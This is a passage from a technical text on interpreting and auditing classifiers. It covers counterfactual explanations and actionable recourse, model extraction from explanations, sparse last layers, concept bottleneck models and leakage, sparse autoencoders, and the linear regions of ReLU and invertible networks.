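Their measure of importance is the size of a feature's contribution when the projection is the baseline, as in the (2, 2) row of the table. The contribution is z·wⱼ²/‖w‖². Only the score z depends on the person, so everyone gets the same ranking of features, by squared weight. Two refused applicants with equal scores get identical explanations even if one has a very low income and the other has many late payments.

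### Measuring distance by the data

Moving to (2, 2) lowers x₁ by 1 and raises x₂ by 1. In the s and d example, which has the same weights, x₂ is the suppressor, yet it changes as much as x₁. Wilming and colleagues use, for illustration, a correlation of 0.8 between the two features' noise and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5. With these values, the nearest counterfactual changes the suppressor slightly more than the informative feature. Haufe and colleagues warn that changing a suppressor in the real world may not affect the outcome that the classifier predicts.

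Ordinary distance treats steps of equal length as equally large, even if the data hardly ever vary in one of those directions. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by using the features' covariance table Σ. It defines the squared length of a step v as vᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ, so a step is long if it goes against the way the features usually vary. The nearest boundary point now minimises

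(x′ − x)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x′ − x), subject to w·x′ + b = 0.

At the minimum, the gradient of the squared length must be parallel to w. Otherwise, sliding along the boundary would shorten the path. The gradient is 2Σ⁻¹(x′ − x), so Σ⁻¹(x′ − x) = −t·w for some number t. Multiplying by Σ gives x′ − x = −t·Σw. Since the score at x′ must be 0, t = z/(wᵀΣw), and

x′ = x − z·Σw/(wᵀΣw) = x − z·a,

where a is the pattern. The shortest path therefore runs along the pattern instead of the weights. Its length is |z|/√(wᵀΣw), which is the score measured in its own standard deviations.

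If s and d are independent and both have a variance of 1, the pattern is (1, 0). The nearest boundary point is then (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 0) = (1, 1), and the uninformative feature doesn't change. The input (3, 1) has s = 2 and d = 1. Moving to (1, 1) lowers s by 2 and leaves d unchanged, so the squared length of the move is 4. Moving to (2, 2) lowers s by 2 and raises d by 1, so the squared length is 4 + 1 = 5.

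This distance also removes the dependence on units. For the lender's refused applicant, ordinary distance gave a counterfactual with 40 euros more and 0.8 fewer late payments. If the standard deviations are 400 euros and 0.8 late payments and the two features are uncorrelated, the new distance gives 172 euros more and 0.14 fewer late payments.

But projecting with the new distance can also change a feature that the rule does not use. The rule that uses only x₁ has the pattern (1, 0.5), so projecting (3, 1) onto its boundary gives (0, −0.5) and changes x₂ as well as x₁. The covariances describe how people differ from one another, which may not be how one person's features would change.

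Ordinary distance is better for showing how the rule's output changes when someone alters an entry in a file, while the covariance version is better for showing what a fairly typical case at the boundary looks like. Neither is enough for advising a refused applicant, because neither takes into account what a person can do.

### What a person can change

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features they can act on. If a person can't change some features, the projection can hold those fixed and use only the weights of the others. The lender's applicant cannot undo past late payments, so the only change left is another 200 euros a month. A projection can still recommend impossible values, such as half a credit card. Every feature in CNAF's rule is a yes or a no, so projection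 would usually produce a household that could not exist.

Ustun and colleagues therefore search a list of allowed changes for each feature. The list for age contains only "no change", the list for education contains only increases, and the list for credit cards contains only whole numbers. Writing aⱼ for the change to feature j, the problem is to

minimise cost(a), subject to Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ ≥ −z,

with every aⱼ taken from its list. The constraint requires the changes to raise the score at least to 0. This is an integer program, a type of problem for which standard software exists. The software represents each allowed change by a variable that is 0 or 1 and selects at most one change per feature. In the experiments, it took less than a tenth of a second to find the cheapest successful change or prove that none exists. The proof matters to an auditor, because a less thorough search that finds nothing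 does not show that a person has no way out.

The cost of a change should reflect how hard it is to make. For audits, Ustun and colleagues use the largest shift in any feature, measured in percentiles of the population. If the lowest cost of a successful change is 0.25, every successful change moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. For advice, they use a cost that rises steeply near the top of a feature's range. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile halves the share of people above and has a cost of log 2 = 0.69, compared with 0.11 for moving from the 50th to the 55th.

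A linear rule always offers everyone recourse if people can act on all of its features and the rule does not give everyone the same answer. A single fixed feature can remove that guarantee. Suppose a rule adds up ten yes-or-no features and requires all ten to be yes. It will always refuse anyone with a no on a feature they cannot change. Ustun and colleagues show that such a rule can still be the most accurate one possible.

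In their first experiment, Ustun and colleagues trained logistic regressions to predict missed credit card payments, using 16 features of 30,000 people. They assumed that people could change only their spending, payments and education. A stronger L1 penalty, which removes features, barely affected the error rate. With weak penalties, everyone who was refused had recourse. With stronger penalties, some people had none, because the rule had lost features they could change. Among people who still had recourse, the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39. A shorter rule is easier to read, but it can leave people with fewer ways to change its decision. A feature that recorded whether people had ever defaulted on a loan prevented some of them from having recourse. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults.

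The second experiment used 150,000 credit records and assumed that people could change everything except their age and number of dependents. One classifier learned from 112,500 records of people of all ages, and the other from the same records with people under 35 removed. Each approved 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first classifier and 0.66 under the second. An auditor who compared only the approval rates would have missed this difference.

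A third experiment used 1,000 German credit records, with gender excluded from the training data. The difficulty of recourse still differed between men and women with the same true outcome and similar predicted risks.

Ustun and colleagues call a list of successful changes a flipset, and propose adding one to the notices that lenders send after refusing credit. But a flipset can contain terrible advice. In the second experiment, one change in a 28-year-old's flipset was to go from no payments 60 to 89 days late to one such payment. The classifier must have given these late payments a favourable weight, probably because they overlap with other late-payment features. A flipset can also fail if a person follows it but meanwhile changes a feature that is not on the list.

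### What an explanation gives away

A flipset also reveals part of the rule. In the first experiment, one refused person could succeed by making a latest payment of $790 instead of $0, by paying $515 and having one more month with a zero balance, or by paying $775 and having one fewer month of low spending. Under the rule, the extra month with a zero balance is therefore equivalent to about $275 of payment, and one fewer month of low spending to about $15. Another option combines both changes with a payment of $500, which is exactly $790 − $275 − $15. Anyone who receives the list can work out the approximate ratios between these three weights, with some error from rounding. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that lenders may refuse to provide flipsets for this reason, and mention a crowdsourced attempt to reconstruct the SCHUFA score years before SCHUFA published its points.

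An auditor learns more from the nearest counterfactual. Under ordinary distance, the step x − x′ is a multiple of w, so Yadav and colleagues need only one query to audit a feature. In the example, an auditor who submits (3, 1) and receives (2, 2) sees that the step is (1, −1) and knows that both features affect the decision. Because (2, 2) lies on the boundary, the auditor can also calculate b = −(1 × 2 − 1 × 2) = 0.

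If the owner returns only yes or no, the auditor needs more queries. Yadav and colleagues describe a simple method in which the auditor submits random pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature under audit. If the decisions differ for 1% of such pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding a difference. A feature with a small weight changes the decision for fewer pairs, so the auditor has to submit more of them.

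A systematic search needs far fewer queries, as long as some other feature is continuous. The auditor starts with an accepted and a refused input that agree on the feature in question, and queries the midpoint between them. The auditor then keeps the half of the line whose ends have different decisions, and repeats the process. After twenty halvings, the ends are about a millionth of the original distance apart, with the boundary between them. The auditor then makes the same change to the feature in both inputs. Unless the feature's weight is tiny, one of the two decisions flips. This takes about two dozen queries, however many features the rule has. A counterfactual therefore saves some work but is not essential for this question.

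How much a counterfactual reveals depends on how the owner measures distance. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one counterfactual is enough to recover the boundary if the distance is differentiable (roughly, if it has no corners). The auditor has to know which distance the owner uses. With the covariance version, the answer for (3, 1) is (1, 1) and the step is (2, 0). An auditor who assumed ordinary distance would wrongly conclude that x₂ has no weight. Multiplying the step by Σ⁻¹ gives (2, −2), the correct direction for the weight vector.

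With other distances, a counterfactual reveals less about the weights. If the owner minimises the sum of the absolute changes, the lender's applicant needs only one fewer late payment, because that feature has the largest weight. The money stays the same, even though it also affects the decision. If the owner minimises the largest single change, the applicant needs 67 euros more and 0.67 fewer late payments, which reveals the signs of the weights but not their sizes. For both distances, Otto and colleagues give a method that recovers a rule with n features from n + 1 well-chosen counterfactuals.

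Some auditors cannot choose their queries and have only past decisions to work with. Otto and colleagues show how these auditors can deduce other decisions without knowing any of the weights. Suppose the lender refused someone with 600 euros and three late payments and accepted someone with 700 euros and two. The score rises steadily along the line from the first applicant to the second, so the lender must also accept anyone further along it, such as someone with 800 euros and one late payment.

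### When the rule is not linear or the answers are not honest

The same deduction can serve as a test. If the lender refused the applicant with 800 euros and one late payment, either the rule is not linear in these features or the three decisions did not come from the same rule.

When a rule is not linear, a counterfactual describes the boundary only near one input. Suppose a lender accepts anyone who has at least 800 euros left each month and no more than two late payments. For an applicant with 600 euros and one late payment, the nearest counterfactual changes only the money, so someone using the single-query audit would conclude that late payments do not count. Yadav and colleagues also tested audits of decision trees, in which the owner returns the path of conditions that led to each decision. For a tree with 1,030 nodes that predicted credit card defaults, they needed an average of 54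 queries to find that it used sex as a feature, compared with 905 for random testing.

Finding the nearest counterfactual can be difficult for other kinds of model. According to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), the difficulty varies greatly with the type of model and is unknown in many cases. An honest owner may therefore return a counterfactual that is not the nearest. Ustun and colleagues note that a linear approximation around an input may find changes that work for a nonlinear model but cannot prove that none exist.

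An honest owner of a linear rule can still mislead an auditor by returning only counterfactuals limited to changes people can make. These never alter age or sex, so the step's entries for those features are always zero, whatever their weights. An auditor who wants to know whether the rule uses a protected feature should ask for counterfactuals without this restriction or rely on yes-or-no answers.

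If the owner answers every query with a model other than the one being audited, Yadav and colleagues see no way for the auditor to detect this from the answers alone. They suggest giving the audited model to a trusted third party, who would answer instead. An owner who expects the auditor to know some real decisions already may give correct decisions but false explanations. The auditor can then submit the supposed counterfactual to check that its decision is different, and sample points closer to the original input to look for a nearer counterfactual. For a linear rule, the halving method also works, since it uses only the decisions.

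The problem is much harder for models in general. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, studies auditors who pool many decisions and explanations from a provider they do not trust and check them for consistency. It proves that the number of queries needed can be impractically large, especially when there are many features.

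## Reading the last layer of a deep network

Deep networks are hard to audit from outside, but most of them end in a linear rule that an auditor with access to the inside can read exactly. A network that sorts photographs into many classes computes one score per class from the same learned features. If h is the vector of activations that reaches the last layer, the score for cats is

z_cat = w_cat·h + b_cat,

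and the class with the highest score wins. The choice between two classes is then an ordinary linear decision rule, with weights w_cat − w_dog, constant b_cat − b_dog and a threshold of 0. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and weights of 0.9 for cats and 0.7 for dogs. It contributes 1.8 to the cat score but only 0.4 to the choice of cat over dog. Adding the same number to a feature's weights for all classes changes no decisions, so an auditor should always compare a weight with the same feature's weights for other classes.

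One obstacle is the number of weights. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 features in its last layer, and ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has about two million weights in that layer. The other is that the features have no names. An auditor can calculate that feature 1,306 contributed 0.4 to a decision without knowing what it responds to.

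### A few features per class

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, deal with the first obstacle by replacing the last layer. They freeze a trained network, so that its features stay the same, and rescale each feature to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then fit new weights with the elastic-net penalty,

λ(α Σ|wⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σwⱼ²),

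where λ sets the strength of the penalty and α sets the mix. With α close to 1, it is almost a pure L1 penalty and sets most weights to exactly zero.

The best λ is unknown in advance, so they fit a whole path of rules. They begin with a λ so large that only the constants remain, then lower it in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, starting each fit from the previous solution. Fitting the path for ImageNet takes about six hours on one graphics processor. Of the rules whose accuracy on held-out data is at most 5% below the best, they pick the one with the fewest features.

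For ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class are enough, and for detecting toxic comments, fewer than ten are enough. The table compares the original (dense) last layer with the new (sparse) one. It also gives the accuracy of each when limited to its highest-weighted features, ten per class for images and five for text. Guessing would be right half the time on the two text tasks.

| Task | Dense, all features | Dense, top features only | Sparse, all features | Sparse, top features only |
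|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| Ten kinds of scene | 83.3% | 83.6% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Film reviews | 91.5% | 53.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

An auditor who lists the five features with the highest weights learns almost nothing about how the dense layer classifies film reviews, because its accuracy without them is still 91.3%. In the dense layer for scenes, the top ten features alone give an accuracy of 83.6% and all the others give 81.2%, so either group could appear to explain the layer's decisions. The sparse layer removes this ambiguity by dropping most of the overlapping features.

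### Can people use the shorter rule?

Wong and colleagues find out what a feature responds to by generating an artificial image that activates it as strongly as possible. For text, they use LIME to find the words that most raise or lower its activation. They then tested whether people could predict a network's behaviour from these images. Online workers saw the images and weights of five features that a network used for an unnamed class, and chose which of three photographs the network would rate highest for that class. The workers were right in 63% of 1,000 tasks with the sparse layer and in 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

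The experiment's design explains part of that gap. The sparse layer used about 39 features per class, so five of them make up far more of the rule than five out of 2,048. The researchers also used a network trained to withstand small, deliberate distortions of its input, because artificial images made from ordinary networks are often hard to interpret. The result may therefore be too optimistic for the networks most companies use.

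The shorter rules exposed faults. The developers of Debiased-BERT, a network that detects toxic comments, had trained it not to treat mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. In the sparse layer, words of this kind made up 43% of the words associated with features that count as evidence against toxicity. Wong and colleagues therefore added the word "christianity" to comments that the network had correctly classified as toxic, and the classification changed to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases.

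For ImageNet, workers looked at photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same feature, described what the photographs had in common, and said whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. They found that the network associated chain-link fences with baseball players and water with snorkels. When the researchers edited a fence or water into other photographs, the sparse layer's prediction changed to "ballplayer" or "snorkel".

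A network with a new last layer is a different classifier from the one in use, so an auditor has to repeat such tests on the original. With its original dense layer, Debiased-BERT changed its prediction in 62.2% of the "christianity" cases, which confirms the fault. The dense image classifier misclassified only some of the edited photographs.

Barberan, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2021), in *NeuroView*, connect the units of every layer directly to the final linear rule, instead of only those of the last hidden layer. They squeeze each unit's output into the range from 0 to 1 and train the whole network from scratch. On ten kinds of scene, a ResNet-18 built this way was right 93.1% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary version. After labelling the units with an existing tool, they found that a chequered texture counted most in favour of "ballroom" and sky most against it, while sky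 counted most in favour of "barn". Each weight measures only a unit's direct effect on the result. A unit in an early layer also affects later units, which have their own weights, so its total effect may be much larger than its direct effect or have the opposite sign.

### Naming the features before training

A concept bottleneck model gives its features names from the start. A network first predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen, such as "black wings", and a second part decides from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, need training examples labelled with both the concepts and the right answer, and compare three ways to train the two parts:

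- In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels, although it receives predicted ones in use.
- In sequential training, the first part learns the concepts, and the second part then learns from its predictions.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

One test used photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts and a linear rule as the second part. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of birds, the independent model 24.0%, and an ordinary network 17.5%. Another test used knee x-rays, with a small network as the second part and ten concepts, such as bone spurs. In that test, the joint and sequential models graded arthritis slightly more accurately than an ordinary network.

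An auditor can replace a predicted concept in such a model with its true value. This shows whether the model made a mistake because it predicted a concept wrongly, such as a bone spur that isn't there, or because it weighed correct concepts badly. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts per image reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But the correction helped less when Koh and colleagues used a linear rule as the second part, and they could not explain why. They also stress that editing a concept shows how the model would respond, not what would happen if a patient's knee changed.

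Concepts can also make a classifier less dependent on irrelevant clues. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's error rate was 62.7% and the joint bottleneck's was 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so each concept appears against several backgrounds in training. The bottleneck's concept predictions were still wrong about twice as often as on the original photographs, which suggests that they also relied partly on the background.

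### Leakage

A feature labelled "black wings" may also contain other information. This is called leakage, and it can make the last layer's weights misleading even if the concept predictions are accurate.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows this with three independent numbers, x, y and z. The right answer is yes if at least two of them are positive, but the bottleneck has only two concepts, "x is positive" and "y is positive". These determine the answer when they agree, but when they disagree, the answer depends on z. Ranking cases by the true concept labels therefore puts a positive case above a negative one at most 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. A jointly trained bottleneck reached 99.9%, so its two concept scores must have carried information about z. Its second part also made x look more important than it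 was.

Training the concepts first does not prevent leakage. In another experiment, a model had to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and should have been useless. The model was still right 69% of the time. A concept score depends on an image's distance from the concept's boundary, so it varies even among images that are clearly not a 4. The second part of the model learned to use that variation.

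Reducing each score to yes or no removes the distance. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this lowered accuracy to about 50% when the concepts were uninformative, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a good deal about where an image lies. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that newer designs that represent each concept by a whole vector leave more room for leakage.

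Researchers measure leakage by comparing how much information a predicted concept contains about the answer with how much its true label contains. A model can have low leakage even if its concepts do not explain its decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the measure to four designs, and the one with almost no leakage predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defends leakage on the grounds that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a strict bottleneck has to be inaccurate. With only 22 bird concepts, a strict model identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with the same concepts and 500 extra, unnamed activations identified 73.3%. The second model's training also penalised wrong answers given after all the concepts had been set to their true values,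 which pushed the model to use the concepts. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five highest-weighted features. Two training runs of the strict model shared 4.5, and without the penalty the two models shared only 2.0.

This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts in much the same way. It does not show how much of a decision those concepts explain, because 500 small contributions can add up to more than five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model also leaves out whatever its concepts miss. With the strict model, though, an auditor can trace every decision to 22 named scores, even if those scores are impure.

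### Naming the features after training

Labelling concepts by hand takes a lot of work, so many recent methods let a network learn features without concept labels and name them afterwards. This works badly if one feature responds to several unrelated things, and shortening the rule does not prevent that. *Take 5* (2023) used five features per class, from a total of 50, and kept 97% to 100% of the original accuracy. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by making every weight 0 or 1, so each class is a short list of features. In one CHiQPM model, the lists for two cowbird species differ only in a feature that responds to a red eye.

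But in *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on images of birds and cars, and some features responded to both. For each of these features, the researchers grouped the images that activated it by which units inside the network were also active. The groups separated birds from cars perfectly, although the method was not given bird or car labels. The researchers could then replace each mixed feature with separate ones.

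A sparse autoencoder is a more common tool for this. It is a small network that rewrites a vector of activations h as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. It first computes a longer vector u and then rebuilds h from it:

u = max(0, E(h − d) + e), ĥ = Du + d.

Training chooses the tables of weights E and D and the constants d and e to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣ|uⱼ|.

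The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty, applied here to the activations in u instead of to weights, so most entries of u are zero for any one input. Ideally, each entry then responds to a single thing. Each column of D is the direction in activation space that the corresponding entry of u adds to the reconstruction.

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) turn these entries into a concept bottleneck. They show the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that activate an entry and ten that don't, and the model proposes a name. The researchers consider this name "only a hypothesis", so instead of attaching it directly to the entry, they have GPT-4.1 mark whether the concept is present in about 1,000 images. A new layer learns to predict those marks, and a sparse linear rule, fitted with the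 solver by Wong and colleagues, then makes the decision. Naming and marking cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used for ImageNet.

To compare methods fairly, De Santis and colleagues adjust the penalty until five concepts, on average, account for at least 95% of the absolute contributions to a class's score. At that setting, accuracy fell from the original network's 76.2% to 72.2% on ImageNet, from 76.7% to 73.7% on birds, and from 79.4% to 72.8% on skin lesions.

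*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao et al., 2026) starts from the entries of a sparse autoencoder and keeps only those needed to imitate an existing classifier. It adds one entry at a time, choosing the one that best accounts for the remaining difference between the two models' outputs. On a news classification task, about 94 entries were enough to reach 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear rule that used 31,477. On six image datasets, the imitation matched the original classifier or came within about two points of it. The imitation also reproduces any shortcut the classifier takes, which is a drawback for a user but helpful to an auditor looking for the shortcut.

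Other methods change the list of concepts, which makes it weaker evidence about the original network. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds concepts that a user wants and the autoencoder lacks. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses language models to give low scores to concepts that describe the background, then discards those concepts. This may improve the new classifier, but an auditor would find no background concepts in the list even if the original network relies on backgrounds.

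### Testing the names

A simple test is to replace the concepts with random words and retrain. De Santis and colleagues did this on the bird photographs. Real names gave better accuracy than random words with three to five contributing concepts, but the difference largely disappeared with ten or more. Accuracy with that many concepts is therefore no evidence that the names mean anything.

They also checked how well the concept layer predicted GPT-4.1's marks on new images. On ImageNet, it ranked an image with the concept above one without it 89% of the time. This shows that the network can learn the concepts as GPT-4.1 applies them, but GPT-4.1 could be consistently wrong. In the skin lesion model, some concepts for ordinary moles referred to skin tone. The researchers suspect that highlighting the skin around the mole changed how that skin looked in the pictures shown to GPT-4.1.

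For text, Stammer and colleagues tested descriptions more directly. One language model described an entry from the documents that activated it most, and a second predicted the entry's activation on other documents from that description alone. Predicted and actual activations had an average correlation of 0.47 on news and 0.53 on medical abstracts. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation, so the descriptions left out most of what these entries do. For images, the researchers used an automated agent that can edit a picture to check, for example, whether an entry responds to colour or shape. They say that verifying the names the agent gives to entries is still an open problem.

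### Has the question only moved?

Lipton's objection that weights on anonymous features have no intuitive meaning applies to all these methods. A last layer can be made arbitrarily simple by moving more of the computation into the earlier layers. If those layers computed the complete score for "cat" and stored it in one feature, the last layer would need only a single weight for cats. Someone reading that layer could then explain each "cat" classification only by the presence of the cat feature.

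De Santis and colleagues examined an earlier bottleneck method that marks each concept only on images of the classes it is supposed to describe, so a network can predict the concept by recognising the class. The method nearly matched the original network's accuracy on birds with an average of 1.5 contributing concepts, and did equally well when the concepts were random words. Its explanations were shorter than those of any bottleneck that actually detects its concepts, but they contained no information about how the network recognised a bird.

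Those who defend splitting a network this way accept that the features remain a problem. De Santis and colleagues write that concept prediction "remains a black-box". Wong and colleagues say they aim to find faults, not to describe the whole decision process. For that purpose, a name only has to be good enough to suggest an experiment. The "christianity" test shows a fault in Debiased-BERT even if the word lists that prompted it describe the features badly. Stammer and colleagues add that people can check a few dozen names by hand, but not thousands.

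The reply is convincing when an auditor finds a fault and then confirms it on the original network, but it is a much weaker reason to clear a classifier. A feature that responds to red eyes in every photograph the auditor has seen may respond to something else in the next one, and the last layer will give it the same weight in both cases.

The split also helps to trace individual errors. Wong and colleagues found that they could correct more than 30% of the sparse layer's mistakes on ImageNet by setting a single feature to zero in each case. They showed workers some of the misclassified photographs alongside artificial images of the features, without naming any class. The workers thought the pattern of the wrong class's top feature was present in 71% of the photographs, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. People can therefore often see what might have caused the error, though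 this does not prove that the network responded to the same part of the photograph.

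## Carrying the explanation back to the input

A refused loan applicant needs reasons stated in terms of income and debts, so an auditor must translate the learned features behind the decision back into the original inputs, which may be measurements, words or pixels. The layers between the input and these features are not linear, so the formulas for contributions and projections do not apply directly. Some networks are piecewise linear, however, and the formulas can be used within each piece. Others are invertible, so features can be mapped back to an input. For the rest, an auditor can search for the decision boundary or fit a linear rule near one input.

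### A separate linear rule for each region

The activation function that keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with 0 is called ReLU. Suppose a network computes two learned features,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 1),

and answers yes if the score 2h₁ − 3h₂ − 1 is at least 0. At the input (3, 0.5), the sum inside h₁ is positive and the one inside h₂ is negative. So h₁ equals x₁ − x₂, h₂ is 0, and the score is 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 = 4. At (3, 2) both sums are positive, so the score is 2(x₁ − x₂) − 3(x₂ − 1) − 1, or 2x₁ − 5x₂ + 2 = −2. The network has four such rules:

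| Region | Features above 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ > x₂ and x₂ ≤ 1 | h₁ | 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 |
| x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > 1 | h₁ and h₂ | 2x₁ − 5x₂ + 2 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ > 1 | h₂ | −3x₂ + 2 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ ≤ 1 | none | −1 |

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, prove that every ReLU network divides up in this way, however many layers it has. For a network with two hidden layers, the score is

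z = w·D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b,

where D₁ and D₂ are tables with a 1 on the diagonal for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. While no unit switches, everything except x is constant, and multiplying out gives one weight per input. Whether a unit is on depends on the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs, so flat surfaces enclose each region. Their method, OpenBox, computes the rules for all regions that contain training data.

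Within a region, an auditor can treat the rule like any other linear rule, but it gives no information about what happens outside that region. For example, both weights are zero at (0.5, 0.8), but x₁ still matters, because raising it to 1.3 changes the answer to yes.

### How many regions, and how large

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that a network with N ReLU units can have up to 2ᴺ regions. Chu and colleagues found far fewer in use. One network with 22 hidden units could have about 4.2 million regions, but its 20,000 training points fell into 266. Two other networks had ten hidden units each, which allows at most 1,024 regions. The one trained to tell ankle boots from bags used 78, and the one trained to tell coats from pullovers used 23.

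They also trained a version of the coat network whose weights could not be negative and were mostly zero. One region contained 7,874 of its 8,000 training images, and the rule there classified 89.4% of them correctly. That same rule would be right on at least 88% of all 8,000 images, while logistic regressions with the same restrictions classified at most 78.2% correctly. A good linear rule for the whole set therefore existed, but fitting the logistic regressions did not find it. Chu and colleagues suggest that the network does better because it separates a few awkward images from the rest, which a linear rule can then classify, but this can't be the main reason. An auditor could describe how the network classified nearly all its training images with one list of 784 pixel weights.

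In a network with millions of units, an exact rule may stop applying after a tiny change to the input. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, before training, the average number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of units, while the average distance to the nearest edge shrinks in inverse proportion. Crossing an edge matters less if the next region has almost the same rule. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) finds that neighbouring regions can become more alike as networks grow, and calls the number of regions a fragile measure of complexity. An auditor learns more by checking how much the weights change between an input and its neighbours than by counting regions. For about half of the test images that Chu and colleagues sampled, the most similar image had exactly the same weights.

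### Exact rules for language models

Today's language models mostly have smooth activation functions, so they do not divide into linear regions. They also rescale their activations and use attention, which averages information from different words with weights that depend on the words themselves. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, still obtains a linear formula for any single text by freezing part of each nonlinear step. One common activation function is x·σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid. At x = 2 it gives 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, and Golden treats the 0.88 as a fixed weight. After the same treatment of the rescaling and the attention weights, the model's output vector is

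y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ,

where xᵢ is the vector for the i-th word or word fragment and Jᵢ is a table of weights. For models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, this sum matched the real output with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic.

The match holds only for the exact text from which Golden computed the tables, and the weights do not necessarily predict the effect of a change. If x rises from 2 to 2.1, the activation function's output rises by 0.109, but multiplying the change by the frozen weight of 0.88 gives 0.088. In a ReLU region, the two numbers would agree.

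The split of credit between words also depends partly on a choice of convention. Llama 3 multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. Golden freezes one and credits the other, but swapping their roles would reproduce the output equally well and could credit different words. The formula therefore accounts exactly for one output under one convention. An auditor who wants to know whether a word mattered still has to change the word and run the model again.

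Ma and Wolfinger (2026) also use regions in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*. They split each layer into piecewise-linear operations, which can only approximate a smooth activation function. They show that the last layer divides activation space into cells, one for each word or fragment the model could produce next, and they use these cells to name activations in earlier layers. Each name is a possible output, so it does not identify the input words that led to the activation.

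### Networks that run backwards

Some networks lose no information between the input and the last layer, so every point in feature space corresponds to exactly one input. Zhuang and colleagues use this to extend their explanation of linear classifiers to a neural network. Each block of the network splits its input into two halves and computes

h₂ = x₂ + F(x₁), then h₁ = x₁ + G(h₂),

where F and G are small networks of any kind. Subtraction undoes both steps, in reverse order:

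x₁ = h₁ − G(h₂), then x₂ = h₂ − F(x₁).

If T stands for all the blocks together, the last layer is a linear rule on h = T(x), with score z = w·h + b. Projecting h onto the flat boundary and running the blocks backwards gives an input on the boundary,

x′ = T⁻¹(h − (z/‖w‖²) w).

For example, let F(x₁) = x₁² and G = 0, and let the score be h₁ + h₂ − 2. The input (1, 2) has the features (1, 3) and a score of 2. Projection gives the features (0, 2), which correspond to the input (0, 2). Both features decrease by 1, but only x₁ changes in the input.

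The point (0, 2) lies on the boundary, but it is not the boundary point nearest to (1, 2) in input space. It is 1 away, while the boundary also passes through roughly (0.32, 1.58), which is 0.80 away. The network's training determines how far apart the features of two inputs are, and nothing makes that distance agree with the distance between the inputs themselves.

To rank the inputs, Zhuang and colleagues multiply each entry of x − x′ by the slope of the score at x and take the absolute value. In the example the slopes are 3 and 1, and the importances are 3 and 0. The score falls by only 2 on the way to the boundary because the slope for x₁ drops from 3 to 1, but the formula uses only the starting slope.

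Researchers applied the method to brain scans of 530 people with autism and 505 without. The inputs were 19,900 correlations, one for each pair of 200 brain regions, measuring how closely activity in the two regions rose and fell together. The network classified 71% of people correctly, compared with 70% for an earlier deep network and 68% for an ordinary network with two layers. Classifying everyone as autistic would have been correct for 51% of people.

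For the three most important correlations, the raw values overlapped heavily between people with and without autism, while the entries of x − x′ separated the two groups. For a linear rule, each entry of x − x′ is the score times a constant, so it is positive for everyone on one side of the boundary and negative for everyone on the other. Any feature with a nonzero weight, even a suppressor, would therefore separate the predicted groups this way, though the paper presents the separation as a strength of the explanations.

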